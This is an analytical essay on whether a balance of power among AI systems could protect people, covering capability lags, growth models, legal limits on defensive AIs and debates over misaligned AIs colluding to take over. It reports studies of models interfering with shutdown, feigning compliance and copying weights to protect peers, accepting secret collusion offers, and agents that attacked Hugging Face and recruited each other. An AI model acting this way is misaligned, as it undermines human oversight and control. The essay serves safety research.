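An assistant that runs on an older model can catch a newer model's tricks only if the newer one isn't too far ahead. The diffusion-and-defence strategy depends on the same condition on a much larger scale. Its supporters hope for a *balance of power among AI systems*, in which no AI system, or coalition of them, can overpower all the others and the people they serve. If one system turned hostile, the others would stop it, but they would have to be willing to do so and nearly as capable as the strongest system.

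### The case for close rivals

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin thinks defence against a dangerous AI is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Many people oppose open-weight models because they think nobody can defend against such an AI, so a well-meaning developer has to reach superintelligence first. If Buterin is right, helping one trusted developer pull ahead is dangerous even if its AI seems aligned, because nobody will have countermeasures if it turns out not to be. Spreading the technology would protect people by keeping other actors close behind the leader. Kokotajlo agreed with him that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that opposition to open source has become riskier.

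Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that society should open AI up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He applied this to AI that behaves badly because of poor design as well as to deliberate misuse. In either case, he argued, smarter, good AIs would take the bad one down, as police and armies do with people.

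The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone had powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. But the police can usually overpower one gunman because they have more people and weapons, and it is unclear whether defenders would have that advantage against the strongest AI.

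LeCun expects the good AIs to be smarter because he thinks that developers will set AI systems' goals and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But if the developer of the strongest system gets its goals wrong, no smarter AI exists to take it down. In an older passage that Muehlhauser quotes, LeCun proposed a specialised AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a malevolent general one, though he marked the idea as not really serious. He argued that the specialised AI would win because its opponent would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. Specialisation might make up for some lag, but LeCun assumed that both systems had the same computing resources.

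### Three ways a lead can develop

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed "polytheistic AI", a world with an AI for every country and perhaps for every company and person. He thought ordinary political theory clearly favoured this over a single central AI, but he feared it would be unstable with superintelligence because one system could easily get ahead. He described three ways capabilities might grow.

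If all the systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's stays fixed. Suppose the leader's capability is 2, the follower's is 1, and both double every year. After four years their capabilities are 32 and 16, so the leader is still twice as capable.

If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. This could happen if more capable systems are better at improving AI. Suppose a system with capability *x* gains 0.1*x*² a year. At first, the leader is growing by 20 per cent a year and the follower by 10 per cent. A system that starts at *x*₀ then reaches

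x(t) = x₀ / (1 − 0.1x₀t)

after *t* years. After four years the leader is at 2/0.2 = 10 and the follower at 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so a ratio of 2 has become 6. The formula makes the leader infinitely capable after five years, so it can only describe part of the journey.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever found it first could immediately use it to find other improvements, and might take over before anyone else caught up. In the example, the leader would go from 2 to 200 while the follower stayed at 1. If the follower made the discovery instead, it would reach 100 and overtake the leader, which would still be at 2. Keeping rivals close therefore doesn't guarantee a balance after such a jump, and with more developers, more of them could make the discovery. A commenter in the discussion Kokotajlo opened worried that the next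 big insight might need so little computing power that a small cloud could run it.

Buterin doubted in the interview that the competitors would "roughly stay within sight of each other". When he argued for diffusion the following year, he described what would protect people if rivals kept up, but he did not claim that they would keep up.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough indication of how quickly capabilities spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months and 7 points.

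The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. AISI also compared hacking abilities, and its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the gap from other organisations' data.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
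|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier report | General | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These lags are short, but we can't tell from them which kind of growth is under way. If two systems follow the same path, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, whether or not the ratio between them is widening. The follower is always one year behind in the exponential example and five years behind in the faster one. The next table shows what a steady four-month lag would mean under the faster formula.

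| Leader's capability | Follower, four months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 100 | 23 | 4.3 |

A lag that is harmless today could become dangerous without getting any longer. Measuring the gap in index points doesn't show whether it is dangerous either, because nobody knows how large a lead would let one system overpower another.

A short time lag can also hide a large gap in capability between a model and the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures how long before each open-weight model's release a closed model first reached the same score. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index the paper uses, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers also found a large gap when they tested how far Kimi K3,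 a Chinese open-weight model, could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It set a new record for open-weight models but was still far behind the leading American models.

Published comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so an outside defender may be further behind than any public test shows. A defender who downloads a model also needs processors to run it. A company running a million copies of its best model would have far more power than a hospital running ten copies of an equally good one.

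The gaps between leading companies matter more for a balance of power because these companies have the processors. Epoch AI's estimates, which treat the closed models as one group, don't measure those gaps. In Britain's hacking tests, GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, which is limited evidence that released models from the top companies can be very close in at least one field. We can infer little from this about their internal models, or about whether the gap would stay small if AI took over the research.

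### Whether six months is too long

Kokotajlo's fear that defenders six months behind would lose depends on how quickly he expected AI to improve. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. By that standard, the leading companies may be close enough, but the open-weight models are already too far behind.

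At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, which Kokotajlo considered unlikely. He expected the extra work of aligning a system to delay its developer by more than three months, which would put that company outside his limit.

A lead of a few months matters so much in his argument because AI research might speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems did all of this research, with many thousands of copies working far faster than people. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A developer six months behind the leader would then be behind by five years of progress at the old pace. They think the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

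LeCun doubts that AI can improve itself so broadly. In a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week (transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026), he said that today's language models can invent things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He did not expect human-level AI within two or three years. But AI research involves much coding and mathematics, so AI could speed it up considerably even if he is right. Waiting for experiments and processors might still keep the speed-up well below tenfold.

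Davidson's reply to Kokotajlo, that six months would be fine, relies on physical construction being slow. A system that designs a better robot in an afternoon still has to mine the metal and build the factory, which gives a follower time to copy the design or prepare a defence.

How much time that allows depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose two countries build robot factories at the same rate, but one starts six months later. If their capacity doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as much as the follower. If it doubles every two months, the leader has eight times as much. Davidson's reply is convincing in the first case, but in the second, physical construction widens the gap instead of slowing the leader down. The reply also doesn't cover attacks that need little construction. An AI could carry out a hacking campaign in much less than six months, and defenders would have to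 rely on whatever they had already installed.

Davidson concluded from Buterin's argument that if followers can hold their own, a world in which only one company solves alignment is much less frightening, and merging all the companies into one project would be a mistake. Kokotajlo expected them to merge anyway. He imagined the leading companies and their AIs spending 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors, partly by selling better products. A rival three months behind can't balance the leader's power once the leader owns it. Regulators could therefore do more to preserve the balance of power by blocking one merger than by funding several weaker competitors.

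### What diffusion costs

The short lag that helps defenders keep up with the leading AI also helps criminals keep up with the defenders. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack as open-weight models catch up. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) weighs the advantages of models that users can adapt to their own needs and work on together against the risk that users will remove the safeguards. The government testers didn't need to remove Kimi K3's safeguards to get its help developing attacks.

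Hendrycks and colleagues propose that society should share a technology widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the second group. They also argue that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but they expect a stronger agent instructed to survive and spread to be much more dangerous.

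LeCun considers such fears greatly exaggerated, and in his speech he compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century. In 2024 he had cited a RAND study that he said found AI did not make it easier to devise a biological weapon. But he was talking about the systems of that time and accepted that future ones were "a different story". Developers' own tests can no longer rule out meaningful help to novices, so that finding is not a good reason to publish the most capable models.

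Diffusion can also increase the number of systems that might be misaligned. Suppose each developer trains one AI, which has an independent 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. With three developers instead of one, the chance that at least one AI is aligned rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent, and so does the chance that at least one is misaligned. Three developers are therefore safer than one if a single aligned AI is enough to prevent a catastrophe, but more dangerous if a single misaligned AI is enough to cause one. If the developers all use similar data and methods, as Demski expected, their systems will tend to fail together, and adding developers will change both chances much less.

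Publishing one model is different from training three because everyone who downloads it gets the same flaws from its training. A million downloads therefore don't provide a million independent chances of an aligned AI. Users can retrain the model, however, and a commenter in the same discussion noted that they already produce many "uncensored" versions. This suggests that publication does more to empower people than to provide independent checks on a misaligned system.

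A larger number of serious competitors may also make each one less careful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin listed this among the standard arguments for centralised AI. Several countries and companies might each believe that winning the race would let them take over the world, and so keep speeding up. A central developer would also find it easier to switch off a dangerous system. As an alternative, Kokotajlo preferred that governments regulate AI development together, which he compared to the UN Security Council. He thought this might work even if attack generally beats defence. Another participant, Noah Weinberger, replied that the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions.

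### Spreading AI without speeding it up

Buterin supports diffusion, but in *My response to AI 2027* he would not say that speeding up the most advanced AI is good just because someone does it openly. He would prefer superintelligence to arrive in 10 years rather than 3, and 30 would be better still. He favoured slowing it down through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exception for the military. LeCun, by contrast, wants progress to be as fast as possible.

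The growth formula gives some support to Buterin's combination. If a treaty halved the growth constant from 0.1 to 0.05, the leader would be at 3.3 after four years and the follower at 1.25, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 6. The ratio would still reach 6 after eight years, so the treaty would only delay the widening of the gap, though defenders could use the four extra years to repair old software. A pause that applied only to the leader would do more, because the follower would catch up in five years if the leader stopped at 2.

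Efforts to spread AI can also advance it. LeCun's current project, Project Tapestry, invites institutions around the world to train a shared open model, each keeping its own data and exchanging only the model's parameters. In the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said such an effort could overtake the companies' private models. If it did, everybody could obtain the strongest model, including anyone who wanted to remove its safeguards. The project held its first workshop in May 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it can overtake the private models.

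A balance of power may not require publishing the strongest models. Buterin suggested in 2024 that regulators should exempt models small enough for consumer hardware, because the main benefits of open models, such as privacy, come from running them at home. Those small models won't hold back a system that runs on a whole data centre. A few independent developers with enough processors would be more useful for that, as would hospitals, utilities and governments that can adopt new models quickly. Giving those organisations supervised access to capable AI would help far fewer criminals than publishing it, but it would leave more power with the organisations chosen.

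How close the followers need to be also depends on the attacker. A much weaker model can help contain an agent that exceeds its task, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the July attack. An AI outside its developer's control will probably fall behind the newest models, so defenders could overtake it if they kept improving their own. If an AI strikes early, defenders have to use the models they already have, and a rival that needs six months to catch up can't help in time. A misaligned AI that the leading company still trusts is the hardest to match, because outsiders may not know how far ahead it is and the company may be using its advice to stay ahead.

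## Testing whether AI systems would oppose or join one another

A rival AI that matches the strongest one protects people only if it takes their side. Supporters of a balance of power usually imagine an aligned system opposing a misaligned one. If no strong system is aligned, people have to hope that the misaligned ones obstruct each other or that one of them accepts an offer to help.

### A defender that has to obey the law

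Suppose a company's aligned AI discovers a rogue AI running on another firm's servers. The aligned AI might be able to break in and delete the copies, but that would be a crime, and the company would be liable. The critics who proposed the single domain theorem consider this legal constraint a major disadvantage for defenders. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money, while the defender has to wait for permission.

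This weakens an argument for optimism, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If aligned AIs can copy any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain power, whichever side starts with more resources should stay ahead. But a law-abiding AI can't copy a strategy that depends on theft.

How much the law restricts a defensive AI depends on who runs it. The critics distinguish five possibilities:

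| Who runs the defensive AI | Where it can act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Its clients' systems | Few legal options on anyone else's |
| Police | Their own country | Only after someone breaks a law |
| Army | Abroad | The laws of war, and the risk of starting one |
| Security service | In secret, at home or abroad | Escalation if another state finds out |
| Head of government, with the AI as close adviser | Wherever the constitution allows | The AI may need a democratic mandate of its own |

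A police AI would be of little use against Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which largely follows the rules while it gains power. A dangerous AI's owner may also try to stop a defender from acting against it, because the owner believes the AI is harmless or even wants it to take over, so the defender would need official authority.

The critics grant that the defender has advantages too. It may have legal access to money, staff and communication channels, and the public and the authorities are more likely to cooperate with it. In July, the agents were using a rented sandbox as a base, and Hugging Face could ask the sandbox's host, Modal, to lock them out, so it didn't have to break in.

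The law also does little to stop people from defending their own property. A hospital needs no warrant to repair its software or cancel a stolen password. The disadvantage matters mainly when defenders must pursue an AI across other people's computers. If a rogue AI doubles its copies every hour and can find enough machines, a six-hour wait for a court order would let it multiply 64-fold. Governments could agree on faster procedures in advance, but a defensive AI authorized to enter any computer would be very dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned.

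People might also shut down the AI systems that could defend them. In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers in every country. One participant recalls that this took a few months, and that by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also shut down every AI that might have competed with it. An exercise is not evidence of what would really happen, but this one exposes a problem with emergency measures such as Buterin's cut in computing power. Such measures would need to spare some trustworthy systems, and someone would have to identify those in advance.

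### Whether separately built systems would fail alike

Having more developers may not make AI systems more varied. Demski expected developers to use similar data and methods even if there were thousands of them, and added that data contamination can already make one AI act like another. This can happen when a developer trains a model on web pages that include another model's writing.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives his argument some support. The study tested eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and all of them sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. Their methods included making deliberate errors, interfering with shutdown, pretending to comply and copying out model weights. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario, in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission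 a server although this would shut down another AI. The company is called OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*, and a model that recognised the name might have behaved as if it were in a story.

The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or possibly something like solidarity among AIs. Solidarity would be a reason to expect AIs to side with each other against people. An aversion to harm would be much less sinister, but it would still be a problem for defence, because a defensive AI that is reluctant to shut down another AI can't do its job.

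Models from six companies shared one fault, but they may not share all their faults. A commenter in the discussion Kokotajlo started pointed out that xAI's Grok already had major alignment problems that DeepSeek's model did not. Having several developers therefore offers some protection, but people should test whether the systems fail in the same situations before treating them as independent.

### If no strong system is aligned

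Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". They wouldn't need the same goals. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems have different goals but still reach a bargain.

A commenter, GideonF, replied that an AI might do better by making a deal with people. If three misaligned AIs take over together and share everything equally, each gets a third of all future resources. One of them could instead offer to defeat the other two with humanity's help, in return for 80 per cent.

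Whether this appeals to the AI depends on how far it trusts people to pay. Let *r* be the probability that they keep their promise. If the AI is equally likely to win on either side, it should choose people when

0.8*r* > 1/3

which means that *r* has to be above about 0.42. So the AI could doubt that people would pay and still prefer their offer.

The condition becomes much harder to meet if the AIs are stronger together. Suppose the three AIs together would win 90 per cent of the time, while one AI siding with people would win 60 per cent. Joining the others is then worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 and siding with people is worth 0.6 × 0.8*r* = 0.48*r*, so *r* has to exceed about 0.63. If the AI and people would win only 30 per cent of the time, joining the other AIs would be the better choice even if people were certain to keep their promise.

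But the AI also has to trust the other AIs. Tom Davidson, replying to Finnveden, thought people had an advantage because they can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep. Misaligned AIs would be breaking the law and lying to seize power, so they would have less reason to believe each other. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. If the AI sees a 50 per cent chance that its partners will give it its one-third share, and its chances of winning are the same on either side, it needs only a 21 per cent chance that people will pay for siding with them to be worthwhile.

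Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises and more on ensuring that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, for example by controlling part of a robot army. Davidson accepted this, but noted that people could try to arrange the same thing with an AI.

A conspiracy among more AIs is harder to sustain, because each member's share is smaller and any of them could inform on the rest. The last column of the table assumes that each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of informing.

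| Misaligned AIs | Equal share for each | Trust needed in a promise of 80% | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.63 | 36% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.42 | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.13 | 89% |

The trust column again assumes equal chances of winning, which is implausible when one AI has to fight nine others. But an informer doesn't have to fight if people can shut down the other AIs before they attack. The last column is too optimistic if the AIs have similar training, because they may all decide the same way. Ten copies of one model might be only slightly more likely than one copy to produce an informer.

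### Whether people could make the deal

Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. He put the chance that people would credibly offer AIs most of the future's resources at less than half, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also pointed out that giving away so much would itself be a great loss.

Davidson replied that people might not have to offer much. If an AI gets less and less benefit from each additional resource, a small share could satisfy it almost as well as a large one. An AI with no use for more than 1 per cent of everything would value an offer of 2 per cent as much as an offer of a third, and if both sides were equally likely to win, it would join whichever it trusted more. Davidson added that a few people could make such an offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden thought a large bitcoin wallet might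 be enough for such an AI, but that a few individuals would struggle to grant legal rights that nobody could later take away. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help, since an AI that could enforce contracts in court would have more reason to expect payment.

Ruthenis objects that a superintelligence that nobody can force to keep its side of a bargain would betray people once it no longer needed them. This is a very good reason not to rely on such a deal if people have a safer choice, such as shutting down all the AIs involved. But if they are otherwise certain to lose, the deal is still worth making, even with an unreliable ally.

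The objection is also weaker against a one-off exchange than against a long alliance. If an AI hands over evidence that another AI is planning an attack, people can check the evidence before giving anything in return, and it doesn't matter whether the informer stays loyal afterwards.

Finnveden thought that if AIs were sufficiently capable, people probably couldn't judge which faction was misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson asked whether this meant that debate, in which AIs argue opposing positions and a human judge decides between them, would stop working. Finnveden said it probably would, mainly because an AI can know things that people can't check, and partly because it can hide a false claim in an argument so complicated that no one can find the error.

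Davidson could still imagine strong evidence that people would understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy out its own weights, or an experiment showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. He conceded that a careful AI might choose only plans that another AI would find hard to expose, though this would limit its options. His argument is most convincing for systems near human ability, whose plots would leave traces that an investigator could follow, and it offers little reassurance about far more capable systems.

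### What models do when someone offers them an alliance

Researchers have tested whether current AI models will team up against others, although nobody can test this with superintelligences. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave models the chance to do so in two four-player games. In one, players bluff about the cards they put down, and the next player can challenge them. In the other, players gather apples but have to keep a river clean for more apples to grow. The researchers offered a player either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic advice for the two of them, told it that this was unfair to the others, and let it refuse.

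Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Qwen2.5-72B's developer, always accepted, so a model's developer isn't a reliable guide to how it will behave.

An alliance also needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but it chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time and Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 had the same difficulty and succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Outside the experiment, a rejected model could ask another partner. Refusal would protect people much better if the model that refused also reported the proposal, but the experiment let it only accept or refuse.

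The refusals were also less principled than they looked. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, both models began to accept:

| Model | Private channel, called unfair | Private channel, neutral wording | Secret advice, called unfair | Secret advice, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |

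Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also turned down fair tools that were available to every player, so its refusal wasn't good evidence that it objected to cheating. A misaligned AI looking for partners probably wouldn't describe its plan as unfair. A developer who tests a model only with openly dishonest proposals could therefore mistake a reaction to the wording for resistance to collusion.

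The instructions also mattered. When the researchers stopped telling GPT-4.1 to maximise its survival and points, it accepted the secret advice only 14 per cent of the time, though it still accepted the private channel every time. The victims in all these games were other AI players, so the results don't show that the same models would join a plot against people.

### When collusion breaks down

Pricing experiments suggest that differences between AIs can make cooperation difficult. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested whether language models acting as competing sellers would keep prices high. Three patient agents, which valued future profits, raised prices by 36 per cent. The increase fell to 11 per cent with four patient agents and 3 per cent with five. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised prices by 10 per cent.

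Collusion failed completely when language models competed with agents that used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error. The Q-learning agents couldn't interpret the pricing patterns that the language models used to invite cooperation. This result supports using defenders with varied designs, but two advanced AIs would both understand ordinary language and could discuss a plan. Moving from two sellers to three made agreement slower but could lead to even higher prices, so adding sellers isn't a simple safeguard either.

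A price-fixing experiment also provides little evidence about AIs whose job is to check each other, which is what a minister would want from a second supplier. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closer. Pairs of agents judge each other's work and must base each verdict on the partner's complete log. They can talk before submitting their verdicts, and some promise to approve each other. The researchers test whether these agreements last after they remove the incentive or bring in a new partner, and they also try penalties, audits and changes to the agents' memories. These tests make sense because companies rotate human auditors for similar reasons. If an agent keeps colluding with its next partner, rotation won't be enough, and the company will also have to clear the agent's memory or check the work independently.

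### What the Hugging Face agents add

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together with hardly any bargaining. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades. Most agents shared what they discovered, and the investigators didn't notice any agents leaving the shared work to others. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group and 25 as having an assignment from another agent.

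This shows that agents can find each other and form a large group within days, even when their developer meant to keep them apart. It is much weaker support for Finnveden's argument. The agents came from one developer, had similar tasks and were trying to fool the same scorer, so they had no conflicting aims to reconcile and no gains to divide. Their training to collaborate may also have contributed.

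No agent told a human, and the few that considered it give some idea why. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some reported problems on the message board instead, including one that asked for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs. Developers could therefore try giving every agent a way to reach a person and telling it that reporting is part of its job. This would take little work to set up, but people would still have to check the reports, as the impostors on Epoch AI's hotline showed.

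The investigation also showed that an AI judging another AI can be too lenient without conspiring with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying.

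### Which attackers other AIs might stop

Other AIs are most likely to help against an agent that exceeds its task, because such an agent usually has no prior arrangement with the AI reviewing it. The reviewer should come from another developer and have access to the full record of what the agent did. It should also be kept off any channel the agent can write to, since the Hugging Face agents recruited most of the other agents they met.

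An AI outside its developer's control may need help from systems that it doesn't run, such as a bank's customer-service agent. Each time it asks one for help, that system could report it. If each request had an independent 2 per cent chance of being reported, the rogue AI would have an 87 per cent chance of being reported at least once in 100 requests. But if it found a model that never reports such requests, it could keep asking copies of that model for help without any of them reporting it.

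An AI that attacks early has little time to form alliances. It also has little to lose, so a modest offer, such as a promise to preserve its weights, might persuade it to inform on others or give itself up. The offer would have to come before the attack, and the AI would have to believe it.

Trusted AIs are in the best position to conspire. If they already advise companies and governments, they can communicate as part of their ordinary work and wait until they have a plan that suits them all. Their owners could restrict and monitor this communication and reward any system that provides evidence against another. Finnveden supported attempts to make collusion harder, but expected it to become extremely difficult to block every opportunity as the AIs grew more capable.
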